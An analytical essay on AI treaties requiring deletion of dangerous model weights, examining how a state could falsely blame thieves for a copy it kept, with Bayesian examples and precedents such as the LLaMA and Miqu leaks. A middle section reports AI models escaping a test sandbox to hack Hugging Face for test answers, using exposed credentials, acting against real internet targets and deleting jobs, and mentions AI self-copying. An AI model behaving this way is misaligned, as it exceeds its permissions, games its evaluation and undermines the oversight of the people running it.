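# Claimed theft as cover for keeping AI model weights under a deletion treaty

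## What a treaty to delete AI models would ask, and why theft complicates it

If governments decided that the most capable AI models were too dangerous to keep, they could agree to destroy them. A deletion clause in their treaty would require every state that signs to destroy all copies of any over-threshold model, meaning one that exceeds a set limit on training computation or capability. A milder alternative is escrow, also called sequestration, in which the model is kept under joint or third-party control and nobody can use it without the agreed consent.

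No treaty in force contains either provision, and few authors have examined how one would work. One difficulty arises only after the deletion. Suppose a state declares that it has destroyed a model, and a year later someone finds that model running on servers abroad. The state then claims theft, saying that hackers took a copy before the deletion. The claim may be true or false, and even if it is true, the state may have secretly kept a copy of its own.

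### Why weights are easy to copy and cheap to run

A trained model consists of its weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights file and suitable chips can run the model without help from the company that made it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte. A file that size fits on a portable drive and would take a little more than five minutes to send over a data-centre link of 25 gigabits per second.

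Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well. An inspector can notice a stolen missile by checking the inventory, but can't detect a copied file this way. Any evidence of the copying is in access logs, network traffic records or somebody's memory, and the developer usually controls the logs.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Training passes an enormous body of data through the model and repeatedly corrects the weights, while running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights without changing them. Barnett puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train a frontier model, and a single cluster of only a few chips to run it.

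That gap matters because treaty proposals generally try to control AI through chips, which are scarce and countable. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft leaves unmonitored any cluster no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a training run of the size the draft forbids. But the standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen hold about 1.3 terabytes, enough to load and run a one-terabyte model. This calculation is not a finding of either work, but Barnett likewise considers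 it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

### What exists so far

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. It would create a coalition under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out inspections. Article IV bans any new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Models that predate the agreement may keep running, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

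No article obliges anyone to delete the weights of an existing model or place them in escrow. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold in mid-2025. Because many of these models are open, Scher and colleagues judge that stopping people from using them is infeasible and that only large modifications can feasibly be stopped.

A few provisions come close to requiring the deletion of models. A party that discovers a forbidden training run must report it and halt it, but the article does not specify what happens to the half-trained model. The destruction certificates in Article V are for chips, and even a broken chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. A state found in violation may have to give up AI hardware. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters so that it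 cannot train or deploy dangerous systems afterwards, but this requirement does not cover its model weights.

The draft treaty works mainly through hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to come before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, and in August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously that dangerous. A treaty signed after someone had trained such a model would need something the draft lacks.

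The MIRI draft has a procedure for accusations, which would presumably apply to a theft claim. A party with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. The Council must agree to the inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, though each would still have its own intelligence services. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version with the same training limits, would remove that veto by letting a majority of a fifteen-member council decide. The MIRI draft also protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations, which would cover an engineer who reports a hidden copy. It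 does not require a party to report the theft of a model, and it sets no standard of evidence for a claim of theft.

Diplomacy is much less advanced, and the reported US-China plans include neither limits on training nor deletion. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to a dialogue that the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not settle which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), so it was unclear whether the theft of a model would count. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought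 the talks might produce a system of incident notices but did not expect comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release.

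### Barnett's argument that nobody can verify a deletion

Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft with three others, considers the case that the draft tries to avoid, in which someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model and other states know it exists. By "catastrophically dangerous" he means a model that could directly cause catastrophic harm, one that could substantially help to build such a model, or one that somebody could modify into either. He asks whether the owner can delete the model and prove that it is gone.

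His answer is that proof may be infeasible even when the owner really has deleted everything. The argument runs as follows.

1. Weights are software, and anyone with access can copy them easily.
2. Ordinary training already produces many copies. Developers run numerous instances of the model on different chips at once, and they save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) throughout the run. The owner therefore has to account for a large and scattered population of files.
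3. Tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not close the matter. Someone could potentially extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical signals such as a chip's power use and so bypasses the events that a log records.
4. The developer could do this too, and far more easily than an outsider, since it has the hardware in its own building.
5. Monitoring begins on some particular date. A copy may have left before then, and later surveillance cannot bring it back.

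From these steps Barnett concludes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem." He recommends that creating such a model should trigger, at a minimum, monitoring of what the developer runs on its chips and continued surveillance to guard against weights leaving the building. He adds that even this may not be enough, because of the fifth step. He considers developing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring.

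The second step describes standard engineering practice and is hard to dispute. The third is more speculative, and Barnett hedges it; he reports no test in which anyone extracted a frontier model from secured hardware this way. The argument depends little on this step, because a developer that keeps its own logs has simpler methods. The fourth step matters most for theft claims, and it has a consequence that Barnett does not spell out. The developer could have used almost any route open to a thief, more easily and with less risk. So a state that shows its security was poor enough for a theft to have happened also shows that keeping a secret copy would have been easy.

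There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Verifying deletion is an unsolved problem but may be solvable, and the paper describes no serious attempt that failed. A hidden copy is also less useful to its holder if inspectors watch all the large clusters, because a few chips can run a model but not thousands of instances of it. Barnett allows that some models might be dangerous only with large amounts of computation at run time, which would confine their dangerous use to monitored clusters. How much this reduces the risk depends on the model. He worries especially about models that can automate AI research, because these could speed up progress in algorithms through inference alone.

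Escrow has the same problem, because a sealed copy in a joint vault does not prove that no other copies exist.

### Four situations after a declared deletion

When a party declares that it has deleted a model, everyone else can't tell whether it secretly kept a copy (a "retained copy") or whether someone took a copy without its consent. Either, both, or neither may have happened, so there are four possible situations.

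| | Nobody stole a copy | Somebody stole a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **The party kept nothing** | The model is gone. | The party complied, and the thief has the model. |
| **The party kept a copy** | The party broke the treaty. A theft claim would be false. | The party broke the treaty. A theft claim would be true. |

On the day of the declaration all four can look the same from outside: wiped servers, a signed statement, perhaps a witnessed erasure. Things change when a surfaced copy appears, that is, when someone finds the supposedly deleted model in use or in circulation. Provided that it really is the same model and not a similar one that someone trained separately, its appearance rules out the top left cell and leaves the other three. (Barnett also raises the prospect of AI systems that copy their own weights to new servers. If the party did not consent to that, the case belongs in the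 right-hand column, with no human thief to catch.)

A true theft claim does not show that a party deleted its own copies. Suppose hackers steal a checkpoint from a party in March, and the party declares deletion in June but keeps a copy on a drive in a vault. In September the model surfaces abroad. Investigators trace the intrusion, find the hackers and confirm the party's account of the theft in every detail. The surfaced copy is then no longer good evidence of cheating, but the investigators have learned nothing about the drive. If they close the case at that point, the theft will have helped the party keep its copy.

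The probability of each cell depends on how often developers lose their weights and how tempted a party is to keep them. Even without those probabilities, the table shows two problems for a treaty.

First, a party that is caught with a copy it kept can falsely blame a thief. The excuse is plausible because model weights have leaked before, and it is hard to refute because a competent thief would have tried to leave no evidence. If the treaty body accepts such claims readily, every violator can prepare this defence in advance, and the deletion clause deters very little.

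The second is the compliant victim, a party that was robbed and then deleted every copy it had. It has given up the model while a thief, possibly a rival state, still has it. When the stolen copy surfaces, the victim is the first suspect and would have to prove that it kept nothing, which on Barnett's argument nobody can yet do. If the treaty body treats a surfaced copy as sufficient evidence of a violation, it will defeat false claims of theft but also punish parties that complied. A state that foresees this has a reason to hide a theft, or to keep a copy after all. A rule lenient enough to spare compliant victims would also let parties that kept their models falsely blame a thief.

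## Leaks and thefts of AI models up to December 2026

Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. In the two best-known cases, the files apparently came from people who had permission to hold them.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a download link for the files on the message board 4chan. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process. It sent takedown notices, but the files had already spread too widely for anyone to recall them, and Meta did not publicly name a leaker.

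The second leak took longer to identify. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Users noticed that it behaved much like the models of Mistral, a French developer that kept its better models on its own servers, and they argued over whether it was a leak or an imitation. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said that Mistral had made the model, an old one, by retraining Meta's openly available Llama 2, and that the leaked copy carried a watermark. The copy was also quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to fewer digits to shrink the file.

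Mensch's post did not explain what the watermark was or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. If each customer's copy carries a different mark, a leaked file can show whose copy got out, so a treaty could require such marks. With Miqu, though, outsiders had to take Mensch's word for the mark, the customer and the age of the model. They had little reason to doubt him. The model was out of date, the admission did Mistral almost no harm, and he suggested on the upload page that the user consider crediting the company. A state accused of breaking a treaty would have much more at stake when explaining a copy that had surfaced.

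Both leaks are weak precedents for the theft such a state would claim. No hacker is publicly known to have broken into Meta or Mistral. Both companies had already sent the weights to outsiders, whereas a model dangerous enough to fall under a deletion clause would presumably have far fewer holders. Whoever leaked LLaMA and Miqu also wanted other people to have them, so the copies appeared in public almost at once. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret, perhaps for years.

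### How well the leading developers protect their weights

The usual measure of how well a model's weights are protected from theft comes from the American research institute RAND (2024). RAND sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and set a security level to match each one.

| Security level | Attackers whom a developer at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
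| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations on routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states on an operation of the highest priority |

Attackers differ greatly in ability. RAND examined 38 routes to the weights, and for one of them it gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of success and the most capable state more than 80 percent. It first advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Few developers did these things in 2024, although RAND thought all of its priority measures were feasible within a year. Its top security level, however, required some measures that nobody could yet carry out.

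On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. According to Reuters's summary in Daily Sabah, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She said that to do better, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow the companies' research.

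Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Anthropic also said that it limits what it publishes about its controls to avoid helping attackers. RAND did not answer questions. OpenAI said it protects its models with several layers of defence, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

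Anthropic's objection is fair, because an assessor who sees only public information may miss defences that the company keeps secret. But the company had already conceded the main point in a risk report published in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of that document, says its appendix on weight security describes protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. Its ten listed controls include limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten.

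Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating. No deletion clause was in force and Anthropic had no missing model to explain, so it had no theft claim to prepare. The same admission would be weaker evidence if a company first made it after its government had begun to negotiate a deletion treaty, because poor security would then be a useful alibi.

The appendix also gives reasons to expect the danger to grow. New computing capacity comes from outside providers, some of them less secure than others. And each time a developer closes a legitimate or semi-legitimate way of using its model without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Anthropic was referring to customer checks and similar restrictions, but a deletion clause would end all legitimate use of the model. Anyone who wanted to use it after the deletion date would need to obtain a copy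 beforehand. Attempted thefts would therefore probably peak in the months before deletion, which is also when a dishonest party would want to claim that one had occurred.

A claimant could easily name a plausible culprit. According to Khaleej Times, the New York Times reported on the same day as the Financial Times story that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching the systems of several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Beijing denies such allegations. If the officials are right, a company at level 3 could hardly promise to keep the same hackers out.

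So nobody could dismiss a theft claim from either company in late 2026 by arguing that its security was too good. The same may be true of other developers, but the December accounts rated only these two, and a treaty between the United States and China would also need a way to judge claims from Chinese developers. RAND designed the levels as guidelines and did not intend them for a compliance regime. A rating shows which attackers could probably have succeeded, but it is not evidence of whether any of them did.

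### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with this if a leak by an authorised holder doesn't count as theft.

The lack of an established case in which a state took a frontier model is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Some victims may never notice that a file was copied, and others may prefer not to tell their customers. Still, a party claiming theft would have no established case to cite as a precedent.

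The nearest thing to a confirmed case since then is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reported both in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026, and investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group that was after money. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

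Accounts differ on what the hackers obtained from Fireworks AI. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the company's statement of 9 November includes model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, mentions partly built AI models and connects them with the first breach. Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

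If the Russian summary is accurate, criminals have now reached model weights in an incident that the victim acknowledges. None of the three accounts identifies the models. Fireworks specialises in open models, so the files may well have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download, and losing those would be much less serious than losing a frontier model. The break-ins are still relevant to theft claims because the second one began at a supplier. Anthropic's appendix describes this weakness, and a developer with excellent security of its own could truthfully report such a loss.

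People sometimes confuse unauthorised access to a model with theft of its weights. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities that the company had kept from general release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of the access, and nobody had accessed the weights. When Fortune (2026) covered unauthorised access to Mythos in April, one security expert concluded that if a random online group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence beyond that inference.

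According to AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*, Semafor reported that the US government restricted exports of Mythos partly because it feared a China-linked group had gained access. The report remains unconfirmed, and Anthropic says officials did not raise China in the export talks.

Under a deletion clause, the difference between using a model and possessing its weights would be decisive. Someone who uses a model through the developer's servers loses access when the developer switches those servers off. A break-in like the one in April therefore can't explain how a deleted model came to be running abroad a year later, and a treaty body should not accept proof of such a break-in as proof that weights were stolen. Stolen access can, however, help someone build an imitation.

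### Distillation as a rival explanation

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model to give it some of that model's abilities. This requires no access to the weights. Distillation is common and can be legitimate. The congressional committees that opened an investigation in 2026 consider it illicit when the developer uses fraudulent accounts, evades access controls or breaks the terms of service, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026.

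American accusations against Chinese developers have become frequent. Anthropic's threat report of 10 September named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report whose third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Both accusers have an interest in making these claims, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and the committee advocates tougher policy.

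Independent technical evidence is more tentative. Researchers looked for signs that the makers of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, had trained them on the written-out reasoning of American models. They found some, but called the results "suggestive but inconclusive", according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. If specialists can't be sure whether two well-known models learned from American ones, a treaty body would struggle to establish where an unfamiliar model on a foreign server came from.

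Distillation may not need much material. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, in assessing the company's defences, defines a successful attack as one in which the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gains a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. To test these defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced what a copyist would gain in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as not yet very robust against someone determined to get round them.

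Investigators who had the surfaced file could in principle tell an imitation from a copy. Two separately trained models contain different numbers, even if one learned from the other's answers. A stolen copy should still match the original closely after rounding like Miqu's, and probably after some further training. But the comparison requires the original, which a party that obeyed a deletion clause no longer has. Unless somebody first recorded suitable measurements of the weights, deleting them destroys the best evidence. Investigators would be even worse off if they could reach the surfaced model only through a remote service, because they would see only its outputs, which are what distillation imitates.

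An accused party could claim distillation instead of theft. It could deny that the surfaced model is a copy of its own and say that a foreign laboratory built a lookalike by training it on outputs obtained through ordinary use of the service. The best evidence for or against this would be the developer's customer records, which might show whether somebody collected enough outputs.

A party could also distil its own model shortly before the deadline, then destroy every copy of the original in front of inspectors. It would have deleted the weights but kept much of the capability. A clause that covers only copies of particular weights would not apply to the new model, although a limit on capability might. If the new model later surfaced, the party could blame foreign distillation, and an inspector who examined the file would find what they would expect if that were true.

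### Who could identify the Hugging Face attacker

AI systems can also carry out intrusions that no person ordered. In July 2026 an intruder broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the site where Miqu had appeared two and a half years earlier. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported tens of thousands of automated actions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*. The intruder reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

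Hugging Face had plenty of forensic evidence and could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. But the company wrote that it did not know which model was behind it, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", according to The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026). It suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable model that had none.

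On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. For the test, the company had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. They escaped from an isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and attacked it to get them. OpenAI began its account with "after investigating, we now know", which suggests that it too had to search its records before it understood what had happened.

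The company's first statement was also incomplete. About a week later it disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, according to Fortune (2026). The models had also run code through a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Hugging Face had examined thousands of the intruder's actions and still suspected the wrong parties. OpenAI publicly identified itself as responsible. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI eventually, since its investigation was still under way and only five days passed between the two announcements. The attack was also not a theft of weights.

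Anthropic's Mythos 5, like OpenAI's agents, went beyond a test. Between 25 and 28 July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access and fewer safeguards than usual. In ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Mythos 5 took most of those actions.

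None of these reports describes an AI system stealing a model's weights. If an AI system did so, the developer might not know, and its government could sincerely but wrongly deny having kept or passed on a copy. A dishonest government could also blame a runaway agent for a deliberate transfer. To tell these cases apart, investigators would want to know what instructions the agent had received and whose account had started it. The developer would normally hold both records.

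The most useful information about these cases repeatedly came from a party with an interest in the answer. Mistral identified Miqu, and OpenAI identified Hugging Face's attacker. Customers of Fireworks depended on Fireworks for information. Notion, a software company, heard of the incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that the hackers might have accessed potential customer data, according to Greig. In a dispute over a deleted model, the developer holding the logs would be the suspect or would answer to a government under suspicion. OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing accident, but a government that had deliberately kept a forbidden model would have much stronger reasons to withhold or alter the records.

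Missing records would not prove that the developer was lying either, because honest companies also have gaps in their records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months up to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In another incident, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents involved. Staff discovered the incident only because the jobs had disappeared,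 and copying a file would not have left such a sign.

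## A party keeps a copy and blames a hacker

Suppose a state, Party A, signs a treaty with a deletion clause and declares in January that it has destroyed its only over-threshold model, but one of its agencies has kept a copy. In autumn of the next year, investigators find the model running on a company's servers in another country. Party A answers that hackers must have taken the weights before the deletion. The other parties don't know about the agency's copy and have to judge how likely it is that A cheated.

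### From the declaration to the theft claim

On the day of the declaration, the other parties can only guess whether A has kept a copy. Suppose they put the chance at 10 percent. This and every other probability in the example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often states would break such a clause or how often thieves would succeed.

When the model surfaces, the other parties must first establish that it is A's. Researchers have built tests for this, mostly to detect commercial theft. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) describes one for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. The owner keeps a subset of the training images secret, and a verifier judges whether a suspect model descends from the owner's. The test is meant to work even if the thief has retrained, rounded or trimmed the weights. But its designers assume that a thief took the model. A positive result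 would show that the surfaced model came from A's, but not who let it out.

The test also assumes an owner who wants to prove descent. A state accused of breaking a treaty might want the test to fail, and it would hold the training records. Descent is easy to establish in Party A's case because Party A concedes that the model is its own when it claims theft.

A party that had deleted everything would conclude that someone must have robbed it and would say so, but a party that had kept a copy would make the same claim. Hearing the claim therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the party kept a copy. Dates, logs and names might change that estimate if investigators can check them.

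### What the surfaced copy proves

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when evidence arrives. For each situation that could have produced the evidence, we multiply the chance of that situation by the chance that it would have produced the evidence. The revised probability that A kept a copy is the share of the total that comes from situations in which A kept one.

Assume that thieves had a 30 percent chance of taking the weights before the deletion, whether or not A meant to keep a copy. Assume also that a retained copy and a stolen copy each have an independent 20 percent chance of surfacing. If both exist, the chance that at least one surfaces is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36 percent.

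| Situation | Chance beforehand | Chance that a copy surfaces | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained only | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Retained and stolen | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.0108 |
| Stolen only | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.054 |
| Neither | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.0788. The situations in which A kept a copy account for 0.0248 of that (0.014 plus 0.0108), or about 31 percent. The discovery has tripled the probability that A kept a copy, but A still probably complied.

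Now suppose A's security was so good that thieves had only a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The joint probabilities become 0.0198 for retained only, 0.00036 for retained and stolen, and 0.0018 for stolen only. The chance that A kept a copy is then about 92 percent. The evidence and the initial opinion of A's honesty are the same in both versions.

At the 30 percent theft rate, A's claim that hackers robbed it is very likely true, since the two situations that involve a theft make up 0.0648 of the 0.0788, or 82 percent. But in a sixth of those cases, A also kept a copy. If investigators proved the theft beyond doubt, the probability of cheating would therefore fall from 31 to about 17 percent. That is still above the original 10 percent, because a model is more likely to surface when two copies exist than when one does. If investigators could show that the copy they found was the one the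 hackers took, the probability would return to exactly 10 percent, its value on the day of the declaration.

A party with good security would gain far more from such proof. At a 1 percent theft rate, proof of the theft would lower the probability of cheating from 92 percent to the same 17 percent.

The result also depends on how much the judges trusted A beforehand. At the 30 percent theft rate, a rival that initially saw a 50 percent chance that A had kept a copy would raise its estimate to 81 percent, while an ally that started at 2 percent would rise to only 8. The two could agree on every fact about the surfaced copy and still vote differently. If no copy had surfaced, the original 10 percent estimate would have dropped only to about 8, because most retained copies in this example never come to light.

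### If someone steals the retained copy

The calculation is too simple because it treats theft and retention as unrelated. A party that keeps a copy can have it stolen after the deletion date as well as before it.

Suppose this raises the chance of theft from 30 to 50 percent for a party that keeps a copy and leaves it at 30 percent for one that doesn't. The probability that A cheated then rises from 31 to 34 percent. It would be 40 percent if thieves robbed every party that kept a copy, and 27 percent if they robbed none of them. This assumption therefore matters much less than the overall chance of theft.

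The date of the theft matters, though, because nobody can steal a model from a party that has already destroyed every copy. If investigators establish that hackers took the file from A in March, two months after the declaration, A's claim of theft is true, but the theft also proves that A broke the treaty. A would have to lie about the date to hide the violation.

The assumption that both kinds of copy surface equally often is more fragile. An intelligence service that stole the model might guard it closely. If stolen copies surfaced only 5 percent of the time and retained ones 20 percent, the probability that A cheated would be 61 percent. Criminals who wanted to sell the model would expose it more often, while A would have strong reasons to keep its copy hidden. If stolen copies surfaced 20 percent of the time and retained ones 5 percent, the probability would be about 17 percent. The treaty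 body should therefore ask whom A is blaming, because a secretive spy agency is a poor explanation for a file that appeared on a public download site.

### Why weak security makes a false excuse credible

A surfaced copy is stronger evidence of cheating the more likely it is to appear if A cheated than if A complied. With a 1 percent chance of theft, a copy is about 100 times as likely to surface if A cheated (0.2016 against 0.002). With a 30 percent chance, it is only about four times as likely (0.248 against 0.06). Poor security therefore weakens the evidence against a dishonest party, because copies also surface more often from honest ones.

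This matters more because A influences the theft rate by deciding how well to protect its model, and it may make that decision with the excuse in mind. Weak security would make a claim of theft more believable, but a rival might then actually steal the model. It would be safer for A to protect the model well and exaggerate the weaknesses afterwards. Leading American developers were reportedly at or just below RAND's security level 3 in late 2026, so a state might not need to exaggerate much.

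The reputations of known thieves also help a party that falsely blames a hacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who sees an attack but is unsure which of several adversaries carried it out. If one adversary becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence tried to direct suspicion at North Korea by using North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

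Thefts could encourage treaty violations through the same effect. Every successful theft by a notorious hacking state makes the next theft claim more believable, even if it is false. Keeping a copy then becomes safer, and presumably more common. The model doesn't fit this case perfectly, because its defender is looking for a single attacker, whereas A and a thief can both be guilty.

Decker (2011), writing about nuclear materials, argues that if someone stole a weapon or material, states that had met a high standard of protection and let others see it would be judged less culpable. A state that had refused to do so would become a suspect. This seems to contradict the calculation, in which good security makes it look worse for A if a copy surfaces.

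The two can be reconciled because Bayes' rule gives the probability that A kept a copy, while Decker is concerned with blame, and a state can deserve blame for carelessness even if it kept nothing. Refusing to protect a model when a treaty requires it may also be a sign of bad intent, which would justify starting from a higher figure than 10 percent. But with a 30 percent chance of theft, the other parties would have to start at 73 percent for a surfaced copy to raise their estimate to 92 percent.

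Better security before the deletion would address the problem more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could know where all copies of a model are if strict rules kept the weights in one data centre, for example. Other states would have to be able to verify that the rules were followed, and the rules would have to stop insiders from taking copies. This would make it harder to steal the weights or keep a copy. It would also give the treaty body a basis for estimating the theft rate if it began early in the model's life. Barnett's objection that a copy may have left before the monitoring started also applies here.

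### Punishing a bad result when nobody may have cheated

A treaty body might punish a party only when it thinks a violation is more likely than not. It would then act against A if the probability of a violation were 92 percent, but not if it were 31 percent. A party with weak security could keep its model, knowing that a surfaced copy alone would never lead to a penalty.

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output. Because demand varies at random, a firm that sees the price fall can't tell whether a rival secretly sold more or customers bought less.

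The firms get round this with a rule that they settle in advance:

1. They choose a trigger price and limit their output for as long as the market price stays above it.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm returns to the output it would choose without the agreement. They do this whatever caused the fall.
3. After a fixed number of periods they all go back to limiting their output.

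A firm that cheats makes more money at once but also makes a price war more likely. If price wars last long enough, cheating is unprofitable and no firm does it. Every price war in the model therefore results from weak demand, and the firms know this. They still have to carry it out, because if they excused low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, firms could cheat without punishment and the agreement would collapse.

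To apply this to deletion, replace the low price with a surfaced copy and weak demand with theft. Let G be what the model is worth to A if A secretly keeps it, and L the penalty A suffers if any copy surfaces, for whatever reason. At the 30 percent theft rate, keeping a copy raises the chance of a penalty from 0.06 to 0.248. Cheating stops paying when

(0.248 − 0.06) × L ≥ G,

so the penalty must be at least 5.3 times the value of the model. At the 1 percent theft rate it must be at least 5.0 times.

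Those two figures are surprisingly close. Under a rule that punishes every surfaced copy, weak security barely reduces deterrence, but it raises the expected loss for parties that complied. With the smallest penalty that deters, that loss is about 1 percent of G at the low theft rate and 32 percent at the high one. If the rule works perfectly, nobody keeps a copy, so every party the treaty body punishes is innocent. The body would know this and, like the firms, would have to punish anyway.

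Writers on nuclear terrorism have considered such a rule. According to an article in Technology Review, after a terrorist nuclear attack the United States would have to establish whether a state had supplied the bomb willingly or lost it to thieves. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material the terrorists used.

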